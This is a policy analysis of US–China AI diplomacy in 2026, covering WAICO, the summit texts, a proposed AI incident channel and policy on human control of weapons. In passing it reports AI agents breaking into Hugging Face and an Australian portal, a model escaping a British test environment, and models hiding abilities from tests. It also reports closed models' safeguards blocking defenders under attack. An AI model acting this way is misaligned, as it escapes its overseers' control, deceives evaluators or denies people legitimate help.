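Membership is open to any state the Council approves. Every member sits on the Council, which decides by consensus if it can and otherwise by two-thirds of the members present and voting. China has no veto under these rules. Magliveras calculates that 13 votes could carry a decision among the original 29 signatories. If only the minimum of 20 members attend and nobody abstains, the number should be 14, because two-thirds of 20 is slightly more than 13.

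The members' formal equality may matter less than it appears to. China is the only member with models near the frontier, it hosts the headquarters, and its companies could donate money if the Council agreed. If 37 countries try to align their technical standards and only one has written many, the others will probably adopt most of that country's standards. SESEC leaves open whether the result will be genuine pluralism or "de facto adoption of Chinese-led standards".

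The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, and Magliveras worries that WAICO could start work as little more than a bilateral arrangement. China's legislature ratified the agreement on November 6, 2026, as reported in Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). China was the first founding member to ratify, out of 38 by then, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

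*Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) quotes an analyst who calls WAICO China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing AI supply chains whose signatories include Japan, Britain, Israel and India. The dates don't really support this, since Li proposed WAICO some months before the United States launched Pax Silica. The comparison is still useful because, according to India's World, WAICO has no Western or strongly Western-aligned members and none are expected to join.

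### September 2026 in New York

On September 22, 2026, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The next day, the heads of two leading American AI companies told the Security Council almost the opposite, Roytburg reported.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that no company or nation could manage AI alone. He proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then develop ways to verify one another's promises, and later a global alert system. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, said the goal was AI that "demonstrably remains under our control".

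Pakistan's foreign minister agreed that keeping human judgment and control was the top priority. But Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, also warned that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, gave the Council an example. OpenAI agents had broken into the company's systems that summer, and when his staff tried to use closed American models to fight them off, the models' safeguards blocked them. They used an open Chinese model instead. Hugging Face makes its money from open models, but the example does show that safeguards can also deny help to people under attack.

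### Are export controls a safety measure?

The Chinese argument, which Pakistan put more briefly, is roughly that advanced chips are general-purpose, so a government that withholds them is withholding medical research and better harvests along with weapons. On this view, one country makes the decision, and the countries it harms can neither vote on it nor appeal it. By the same argument, if safety is accepted as a good enough reason, whoever leads in AI can keep everyone else behind indefinitely by calling them unsafe. Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist quoted in Asia Times (2026), accuses Washington of using AI talks to push global rules that would lock other nations into permanent disadvantage.

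Washington has mostly defended the controls on grounds other than safety, so "in the name of safety" is not quite accurate. The Action Plan describes "denying our foreign adversaries access" to computing power as a matter of geostrategic competition and national security. That justification is more candid than the one Pakistan was criticizing. Washington also concedes much of the Chinese complaint by stating that the purpose is to deny access.

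American export controls on chips depend mainly on which country the buyer is in, so good safeguards do not help a laboratory in Beijing buy them. Controls designed for AI safety would depend on the laboratory's safeguards instead. The American controls might still improve safety by giving the United States a longer lead and hence more time for testing, but only if American developers use the time that way, which the administration does not require.

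Washington's own conduct has weakened the security case for the controls too. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved customers in China if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that such sales endanger national security. According to Asia Times, Chinese companies have also gotten around the controls by importing chips through smugglers, renting data centers in Southeast Asia, and training models on the output of American ones. The Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked third on one index in August 2026, behind two American models, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026).

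China doesn't follow the principle consistently either. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on rare earths, which chipmakers and many other manufacturers need, and cited its own national security. It suspended most of them within weeks, after a deal with Trump, but foreign manufacturers had already learned that Beijing would also use a supply chain as leverage. In June 2026 an official told reporters that China "firmly rejected" closed development models and technological monopolies (Zhao, 2026, *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*), yet China has a near-monopoly in processing rare earths. Its complaint about American policy has some force, but Beijing is not in a strong position to state it as a universal rule.

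### Would the UN slow anyone down?

In the Action Plan, the White House said that too many international bodies had promoted "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had tried to shape these bodies' standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

The first charge is weak when applied to the existing bodies. Magliveras, who is skeptical of the UN, writes that its current initiatives cannot produce binding regulation of AI and that nobody there is discussing a treaty. The UN's panel of 40 scientists has no power to delay a product launch. A stronger version of the argument is that regulators in Brussels or Brasília might later borrow the panel's definitions for their own laws, and an American company would then have to obey rules that began in a UN report. This could happen, but those regulators can write strict rules without the UN, as the EU has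 already done.

The charge about authoritarian influence is stronger. Each country has one vote in the General Assembly, and many member governments are not democracies. Technical standards are also worth influencing, because a country that adopts one for surveillance cameras tends to buy cameras that meet it. Vance had warned in Paris that authoritarian regimes were using AI to censor and to spread propaganda, according to Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*. Chinese content rules show why he might worry about China exporting such rules.

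American policy since then has probably increased Chinese influence, because the United States can't vote against Chinese standards in bodies it has left. The Action Plan told diplomats to use the country's position in international bodies to argue for the American approach. But the day before publishing the plan, the administration announced that the United States would leave UNESCO, and the following February it voted against the scientific panel with one ally. Tech Policy Press' *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* calls the administration's attitude to such bodies "dubious and often inconsistent". Basu, quoted in India's World, says Washington is rapidly retreating from the processes that set norms for AI and cybersecurity.

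The administration's record best fits the principle that the United States should accept no rules it does not control. The administration does not reject international rules as such. It expects foreign companies to obey American export rules on goods they make abroad, and is prepared to use tariffs against allies that won't cooperate. In the same week as Trump's speech, Bessent offered China a formal channel for reporting AI incidents.

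China's record at the UN is more consistent, but consistency has required little of it, since neither of the two new bodies it supported can inspect a Chinese laboratory. It then created WAICO, an organization outside the UN with headquarters in Shanghai, while still describing the UN as the main channel. Guterres seemed untroubled and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). China will have to choose between WAICO's standards and the UN's if they ever differ.

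### What a developing country gets

China offers access and institutions, while the United States relies on its control of chips and other core technology, according to INSS (2026), an Israeli research institute. The Chinese offer is easier for a government with a small budget to accept. Chinese companies give away strong models that anyone can download and adapt, and Beijing does not ask members to cut ties with anyone.

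The aid is modest, however. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years. Even if only the 36 other countries that belonged to WAICO in August 2026 shared them equally, each would get about 28 a year. He also offered 30 countries a Chinese weather-warning tool, which might save more lives than anything in WAICO's charter.

Cronin warns in *How US Can Counter China's Emerging Tech Trap* that Chinese models, training, standards and infrastructure will together leave countries dependent on Beijing. The danger varies greatly by component. Nobody can take back a model that Zambia's health ministry has already downloaded. But Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs hardware that few ministries own, so Zambia would probably rent computing power or ask a Chinese company to build a data center. Either would be much harder to replace than the model. The ministry would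 also be responsible for the model's safety and might have nobody able to test it.

A country that chooses American AI gets the best models and chips, with some assurance that they meet US security requirements. In return, it may have to adopt export controls against China, which could be its largest trading partner. Its access also depends on decisions in Washington. In June 2026, Anthropic's foreign customers lost two models through no fault of their own when the US government restricted those models. Access can also be a political reward. The United States relaxed its chip limits for the United Arab Emirates after the Emirates' support in the conflict with Iran, according to a headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

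Many governments have so far avoided taking sides. Brazil, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Senegal, Serbia and South Africa all signed both the Paris statement and the WAICO agreement. A WAICO member can still buy American chips if the US government allows the sale, and competition between American and Chinese suppliers may lower the prices it pays. Staying neutral will be harder if the United States treats WAICO membership as a reason to refuse an export license, or if WAICO's technical standards work properly only with Chinese equipment.

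## The three Trump–Xi summits of 2026

The United States and China resumed talks about AI two years after the Geneva meeting, while still arguing over who should write AI rules for the rest of the world. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. By early December the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but had published almost nothing about how either would work.

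### Beijing in May

Trump's trip to Beijing was the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. Treasury Secretary Bessent spoke of a protocol on "best practices" for AI, and China confirmed after the visit that the two governments would hold a dialogue on the subject.

The White House fact sheet on the visit does not mention AI or the two governments' plan to discuss it. It covers 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases, rare earths, beef and poultry, and new boards of trade and investment.

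The White House may have left AI out because the two sides had no agreed wording, or because it did not fit a document about benefits for workers and farmers. The new Board of Trade was unlikely to help China with its main complaint, because the board's job is to manage trade in "non-sensitive goods", which probably would not include advanced chips.

### The New York talks

Bessent had a more specific proposal by September 20, when he and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), he suggested that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He presented this as a communication channel, not a treaty.

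Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Washington had set the same limit before the 2024 Geneva talks, without much success. This time Li called the talks "not bad". Xinhua's account listed AI among the subjects but did not address Bessent's proposal. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026) also reports only that the officials had discussed the channel.

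Four days later, China's commerce ministry described the same meeting in grander terms. A spokesman said the two countries had held their "first dialogue on AI" under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

If AI stays within that mechanism, the officials who negotiate tariffs will also run the AI talks. Bessent and He meet fairly often, so they would discuss AI regularly instead of waiting months for a separate meeting, as happened in 2024. But a quarrel over tariffs or rare earths could interrupt the AI talks. Neither man is an AI specialist, though the lower-level officials who continued the New York meetings the next day may have included some.

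### What Xi and Trump said in Washington

Xi made a state visit to the United States from September 23 to 25. Before the closed talks on September 24, he said publicly that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control" (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). According to the newspaper, this was the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

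Hours earlier, Trump had posted that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", adding, "That is China's position also." His claim is partly right, in that neither government was asking for a slowdown. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that Chinese leaders and state media had attacked the call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei for slower development as "fearmongering" meant to help the United States.

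But Xi had also called for laws, early warning and common international rules in Shanghai in July. In his post, Trump treated a slowdown and new safeguards as the same thing, though a government can reject a slowdown and still want new safeguards.

The presidents then talked for about 90 minutes in the Oval Office. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) compares Trump's post with the Chinese account of the conversation, in which Xi proposed that the two sides continue their dialogue and "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". In that account, Trump also called for more cooperation and said that "AI concerns the future of humanity", which is quite different from his posts about a hoax. The White House had published no readout by the next morning, so the only official record of the remark at that point was Chinese. Beijing had an obvious interest in showing Trump as a willing partner,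 though he may well have said it.

In 2026 Xi did most of the talking about AI risk and control, while Trump played the subject down. At Woodside in 2023, the Americans had been the ones who stressed the risks.

### The texts of September 25 and 26, line by line

The White House published a fact sheet on the visit late on Friday, September 25. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) the next day. AI is seventh of the eight items on the Chinese list. The AI passages in the two documents are so similar that officials from the two countries must have negotiated the wording.

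| White House | Chinese foreign ministry | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| "The two countries established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "The two sides agree on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" | Name of the technology, order of the countries, and whether the dialogue already exists |
| "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" | Name only |
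| "The next exchange will occur by November 2026" | "The next exchange will occur in November 2026" | A deadline in one, a month in the other |
| "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "agree to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" | Name only |

#### A dialogue, established or agreed

The American version describes the dialogue as already existing, not as something the two sides have agreed to create, as the Chinese version does. The difference probably matters little, because both texts refer to the "next" exchange, which implies an earlier one. That was most likely the New York meeting, which the Chinese commerce ministry had just called a first dialogue.

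#### Risks and benefits

China's main concession is in the second line, where it agreed to talks about "risks". It had mentioned no danger after Woodside. The Americans also accepted "benefits", which gives Chinese officials an opening to raise access to technology. A Chinese delegate could argue that chip controls deny people the benefits of AI and are therefore on the agenda, whatever Greer says.

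#### By November or in November

A meeting in October would have met the American deadline but not the Chinese one. The texts also don't define "exchange", which could mean a day of talks between specialists or a short conversation between ministers. This ambiguity became important in November.

#### SI or AI

According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese ministry did not use the term in its list. Two days later the foreign ministry's spokesman still spoke of "AI", as did Foreign Minister Wang Yi in October and Xi in November. Either China agreed to use the term and then did not, or, more likely, Chinese officials had only agreed not to object to Trump's name for the technology.

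The difference would be harmless as long as both governments used the two names for the same thing. Trump's September order replaces "AI" with "SI", so the term covers a spam filter as well as a frontier model. But most researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human ability. An American official who did not want to report an embarrassing incident could use that narrower meaning to argue that the model involved was not super intelligence. The order makes this a poor argument, but the September texts do not rule it out.

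Neither passage contains the words "safety", "testing" or "human control". Xi had used the phrase "human control" in public the day before the White House released its fact sheet, and it remained in China's own account of the talks. The governments had agreed to discuss risks without agreeing on any principle for dealing with them.

### Two ideas of where the dialogue leads

American and Chinese officials began to explain the agreement within days. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). On September 28 a reporter asked Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. Guo replied that the UN should be the main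 channel (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

In effect, both men said that the dialogue would not govern AI for the world. Kratsios did not want anyone to do that, while Guo wanted the UN to do it. Guo also called the dialogue "integral" to a stable relationship between the two countries. This supports the newsletter Geopolitechs' reading of the Geneva talks, which was that Beijing values AI talks partly for their effect on the wider relationship.

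Wang Yi went further on October 23, telling two American visitors that China and the United States should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). This is close to what Kratsios had ruled out. It is also in tension with China's usual position that every country should have a say, since the two leading powers would be discussing rules for everyone else. Wang might answer that the two countries would take their ideas to the UN afterwards.

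### From Bessent's speech to Shenzhen

On November 10, Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to The Straits Times, he said the coming summit would advance the dialogue, which was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". His plans to exchange methods for testing models and for keeping human judgment in command went beyond the September texts. He also warned that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide".

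On November 16, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. The timing suggests Washington meant to keep the dialogue and the chip controls separate. Beijing did not cancel the meeting, so it presumably accepted this for the moment. But *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips among the big disputes that remained.

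Trump and Xi met on November 19 at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more "communication and coordination" to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. Coordination is more ambitious than the exchange of views they had agreed on in September. Xi had also spoken then of misuse and abuse, which are things people do with AI, while "safety risks" could include faults in the AI itself. The Chinese word translated as "safety" is almost certainly *anquan*, though, so the change may be smaller than it looks in English.

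This time the Chinese account includes no remarks by Trump about AI and does not mention the dialogue or the incident channel. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) presents the result more favorably. It reports that the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, and that Trump said they had discussed super intelligence without going into a definition. The Chinese account does not use the phrase "minimum guardrails". Even if the leaders did agree on guardrails, they did not say publicly what they were, and the term could cover anything from a ban to a telephone hotline.

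Bessent returned with one more result, an understanding that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI.

### Whether the November session met

It is unclear whether the dialogue held its November session. On November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due. Neither the Chinese account of the summit two days later nor Reuters' account of Bessent's November 20 interview, carried in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), reports a session. Bessent was describing the trip's achievements, so he would have had good reason to mention the session if the specialists had met and made progress.

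The specialists may have met quietly, or both governments may count the summit as the "exchange" they had promised. The wording would allow this, but leaders with trade and Taiwan to discuss would hardly have had time to compare methods of testing models. If the summit was the exchange, the two governments had not yet done the work Bessent described.

The other results of the Shenzhen summit were also mostly plans. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship and left the details of their tariff cuts for later. The presidents expect to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Bessent called Chinese AI models "dangerous", said attackers were using them in cyberattacks, and argued that the best defense was for American laboratories to stay ahead. He did not propose using a warning channel for such attacks, though one could help with them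 too.

### How an incident channel would work

If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing would see an attack coming from American computers and might conclude that the US government had ordered it. With a channel between the two governments, Washington could quickly tell them which system was responsible, that nobody had ordered the attack, and what the company was doing to stop it. Beijing could then block the agent instead of retaliating.

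To do this, the two governments would have to settle what triggers an alert, who sends and receives it, what it contains and what the other side may do with it. By early December, they had answered none of these questions in public.

#### What would trigger an alert

Bessent has described the trigger for alerts in two ways. In New York, he proposed alerts for incidents serious enough to be national security events. By November, according to EconoTimes, he wanted either side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. Some incidents of 2026 would meet only one of these tests, as would others that could easily happen.

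| Incident | A national security event? | The sender's own model? |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent gets into an Australian government portal (June 2026) | Perhaps for Australia, hardly for China | Yes |
| OpenAI agents break into the company Hugging Face (July 2026) | Doubtful | Yes |
| The Chinese model Kimi K3 bypasses a British test environment (August 2026) | Probably not | Yes |
| Criminals use a downloaded Chinese model against American hospitals (hypothetical) | Yes | Yes, but its developer may not know |
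| One government uses AI to hack the other (hypothetical) | Yes | Yes, but no government would report itself |

The first three incidents all involved a model doing something its developer had not intended, the kind of event that worries AI safety researchers most. Under the September test, the governments might have reported none of them to each other. The November test would probably cover more incidents, depending on what "serious" means. A low threshold would be better at first, because warnings about minor incidents would give officials practice before a major one. But it would also produce more alerts that embarrass the sender, so both governments will probably prefer a high threshold.

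There was also some disagreement about the kind of danger. According to Stanciuc, Nikkei reported before the New York talks that the Americans intended to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents, and to ask laboratories on both sides to share information about threats. With companies as well as governments contributing, that channel would be much busier than the one in the September texts, which provide only for a channel between the two countries.

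#### Who would staff it

EconoTimes notes that public statements do not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Bessent negotiated it, but the Treasury is an odd choice to receive an urgent warning about an escaped AI agent, since the NSA and CAISI know far more about models. In China, the commerce ministry handled the first exchange, while the Cyberspace Administration regulates the companies. The people on duty would need the technical knowledge to understand a warning and the authority to act on it.

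They would also need to know that an incident had happened. In a case like the Hugging Face breach, American officials could warn Beijing only after OpenAI had warned them. China may be slightly better prepared, because TC260's emergency guide already sorts AI incidents into four levels of severity. The two governments could start by agreeing that incidents at the top level always require an alert.

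#### What the alert would contain, and whether anyone would believe it

The most valuable part of an alert would be the government's assurance that it had not ordered the attack. This would also be the hardest part to believe, since a government that had ordered the attack would say the same. To be believed, the sender would have to include evidence, such as records of what the agent did. Those records might reveal how a company's best model works or which weaknesses it found. Neither government has promised not to exploit or publicize such information.

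Berkowitz writes that some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. The comparison makes the channel sound somewhat better than it is, because American and Chinese officials have not agreed on what an AI incident is, whereas American and Soviet leaders knew what a nuclear launch was.

Crisis calls also work only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China had declined a call from the American defense secretary. Beijing is apparently willing to work on this problem, since its foreign ministry reported in the same September list that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

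### What the talks should aim for

Analysts disagree about how much the dialogue should aim for. Sheehan wants each country to make its own systems safer without waiting for a joint agreement. MacCarthy and Schonander oppose even seeking shared norms. Others want limits of some kind. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wants constraints, the technology analyst Paul Triolo wants red lines, and the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, wants talks on how fast companies develop more capable AI.

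Safety in parallel is closest to what Bessent proposed in November. Governments that exchange testing methods can improve their own tests without trusting each other much, and neither has to prove that it has kept a promise. But this approach depends on what each government does at home. American reviews are voluntary and China's compulsory tests mostly cover content, so the two governments could work in parallel for years and still leave the most dangerous behavior untested. Some of the methods are also sensitive, because a good test of whether a model can build a weapon contains a fair amount of information about how to build one.

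There is a reasonable case against seeking norms. The two governments have already endorsed many, to little practical effect, and the one sentence on nuclear weapons they agreed on in Lima took more than a year to negotiate. Negotiators could spend that time on a list of contacts and a format for alerts. But even an incident channel requires a small shared norm, because both sides must agree that certain events are serious enough to report.

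A red line would be a specific act or ability that both governments agree to prevent. Helping amateurs make biological weapons is a good candidate, since both already treat it as a danger in their own texts. Compliance would be hard to check. If a model can detect a test and hide its abilities, as TC260 reported in version 3.0 of its framework, its developer may honestly believe that the model complies. And neither government is likely to let the other inspect its laboratories.

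An agreement on pace would be harder still, since neither government wants a slowdown. A pause would also favor the country that is ahead by preserving its lead while the pause lasted. China would probably ask for chips in return, and the United States had just tightened its limits on them. But only an agreement on pace would address the pressure on companies to hurry. Exchanging testing methods or setting up an incident channel would not give a laboratory a reason to slow down if it believes its rival won't.

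These proposals depend partly on different guesses about what China wants. If it mainly wants a calmer relationship and access to technology, ambitious demands will turn the talks into another argument about chips, while modest ones may at least produce a working channel. If Xi means what he has been saying about human control, the United States could ask for more than it has, but it has not yet tested whether he does. The United States proposed an alert system, and China agreed to one within a week without getting anything on chips in return. That is mildly encouraging, though China has not had to send an alert yet.

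## Human control of weapons and nuclear launch, 2012 to 2026

The most specific promise about AI that the US and Chinese governments have both published is that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024. After the Shenzhen summit two years later, Treasury Secretary Bessent described a broader understanding on military decisions, but China has not. Before these statements, the Pentagon had spent a decade refining its own policy on autonomous weapons, and Chinese diplomats had given the United Nations a quite different view of what human control requires.

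### The Pentagon's standard

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) required weapon designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its replacement, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), keeps the phrase. According to CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, the phrase had been central to the American position at the UN, so changing it would have been very significant.

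Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, even if an operator is watching and could stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon, such as a missile that homes in on a ship chosen by a sailor, attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 sets an approval procedure for autonomous weapons, though people often mistake it for a ban. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. Substantial changes to its algorithms, mission or intended targets may require a new review. The directive exempts some weapons, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they fire at objects such as missiles and not at people. The deputy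 secretary can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

The Arms Control Association notes that the 2023 text again leaves "appropriate levels" undefined, and Human Rights Watch (2023) calls this a missed opportunity to add clarity. American diplomats told the UN in 2018 that the flexibility was deliberate. Their position is reasonable, since a ship's crew facing ten incoming missiles can't approve each shot, while an officer choosing a building in a city usually has time to think. But such a flexible standard makes it very hard for an outsider to show that the Pentagon has violated it.

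The engineering requirements are more specific. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop the attack or request instructions from the operator. Operators must have clear procedures for switching off its functions.

The directive also incorporates the principles that the defense secretary adopted in February 2020, under which military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable", the principle closest to human control, means that people can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in ways they did not intend.

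The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities or mines. The cyber exclusion matters more now than in 2012, because hacking is the ability of 2026's frontier models that most worried Washington. The directive also binds only the Defense Department. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic points out that it does not cover the CIA, which has flown armed drones abroad.

### Changes since 2025

The Pentagon does not appear to have replaced the 2023 directive under Trump. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favors an update because people still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means.

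In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused to drop its own limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, which led to the dispute with the Pentagon. No American statute specifically bans autonomous weapons, so once suppliers give up such limits, the main restraint left is the directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite or waive.

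In September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command, according to Peniston (2026) in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that exactly two months later, the officials setting it up issued a memo with deadlines. The memo came less than two weeks after Shenzhen. The new command shows that the Pentagon expects to use many more autonomous weapons, though creating it does not contradict a promise to keep people involved.

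### What China would ban

China gave its definition in April 2018, in a paper for UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons. It listed five characteristics:

- The weapon carries enough force to kill.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point in its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions or targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

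Chinese diplomats said the same week that they would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them.

China would give up very little under such a ban. The paper says the definition should include all five characteristics, and few commanders would want a weapon with all of them, since it might attack their own troops. The laws of war also already prohibit indiscriminate weapons.

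In its December 2021 paper on military AI, China asked governments to keep weapons under human control and make sure people can suspend them at any time. It also asked major powers not to use AI to seek absolute military advantage, a request presumably aimed at the United States. In 2022 Chinese diplomats called weapons with the five characteristics "unacceptable". They said "acceptable" weapons could be highly autonomous but would always be under human control, could be suspended at any time, and could comply with the laws of war.

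### The weapons in between

The United States defines autonomous weapons broadly but only requires that they be reviewed. China supports a ban on autonomous weapons, which it defines so narrowly that the ban would cover almost nothing. Most of the autonomous weapons that armies want therefore meet the US definition and fall outside China's proposed ban.

| Weapon | Pentagon directive | Chinese papers |
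|---|---|---|
| Missile that homes in on a ship chosen by a sailor | Semi-autonomous, no senior review | Outside the ban |
| Ship's gun that shoots down missiles by itself while a sailor can stop it | Autonomous, but exempt from senior review | Acceptable |
| Drone that searches an area for tanks and attacks them, with a working radio link | Autonomous, needs senior review | Acceptable if it obeys the laws of war |
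| The same drone after an enemy has jammed the link | Autonomous, may continue within the commander's limits | Neither acceptable nor unacceptable |
| Drone that attacks anything, cannot be stopped and changes its own behavior | Autonomous, almost certain to fail review | Unacceptable |

The jammed drone is the hardest case to classify. It fails China's test for an acceptable weapon because nobody can suspend it, but it isn't unacceptable either, because it still distinguishes tanks from buses and doesn't rewrite its own behavior. Jamming is common in modern war and is one of the main reasons to give a drone autonomy.

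China's phrase "at any time", read literally, is stricter than the American standard. An American commander can exercise judgment before launch, by choosing the area, duration and kind of target, and then leave the weapon to operate on its own. Under the Chinese wording, someone would have to be able to stop the weapon until the attack was over. But China has not published an approval procedure like the Pentagon's, so outsiders cannot tell whether its engineers must meet the stricter test.

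### Who signed what

In February 2023 the Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. The United States and China joined about 60 countries in endorsing its call to action, a general appeal for responsible use that imposed no obligations.

At the same summit, the Biden administration presented its own Political Declaration on military AI, which it revised that November. It calls for legal reviews of weapons, senior oversight of high-consequence uses, thorough testing, and the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. By late 2024 more than 50 countries had endorsed it, but China had not. Much of its wording closely follows the Pentagon's 2020 principles, so China would have been endorsing language close to that of US military policy.

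The second REAIM summit met in Seoul in September 2024. About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed its Blueprint for Action. China attended but did not endorse it. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the closing text. Neither the United States nor China signed, though both had signed the first summit's text three years earlier and none of the three texts was binding.

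### The Lima sentence

The United States had its own policy on AI and nuclear launch before it sought a joint one with China. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. In the February 2023 draft of the Political Declaration, the United States asked every country to do the same, but it removed the request before November, perhaps to attract more signatories.

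China was slow to agree. Before Biden and Xi met at Woodside in November 2023, the South China Morning Post reported that they were ready to pledge limits on AI in nuclear command and autonomous weapons, but they announced no such pledge. In May 2024, the month of the Geneva talks, an American arms control official publicly invited China and Russia to match the American, British and French commitment. In July, China suspended its nuclear arms control talks with Washington over weapons sales to Taiwan. In September, China didn't endorse the Seoul blueprint, which repeated the broad language on "informing and executing" nuclear decisions.

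Biden and Xi met in Lima on November 16, 2024. According to the White House statement, as quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". An official Chinese summary made the same point. Bangkok Post's *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that this was the first such declaration by the two countries.

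The sentence has no legal force. The presidents signed no treaty, and each government included the point in its own account of the meeting. Affirming a need is also a little weaker than promising to act. The sentence does not appear in Xinhua's published version of the Chinese list of results from September 2026 or in the Chinese account of Shenzhen.

When Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 not to give AI control over nuclear weapons, Jake Sullivan said neither country had been about to do so, and called human control of the decision to use them "a good place to start" (The Star, *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons*, 2024).

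### What it leaves out

The Lima sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The earlier American language also covered the actions that inform a decision and carry it out, which include most of the plausible uses of AI. This difference may well have influenced China's choice to accept the Lima sentence two months after declining to endorse the Seoul document, but China has not said whether it did.

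#### Early warning

AI could sort satellite and radar data and report that missiles are on the way. The president would still decide whether to launch, but would have perhaps ten minutes and only the AI's report to rely on.

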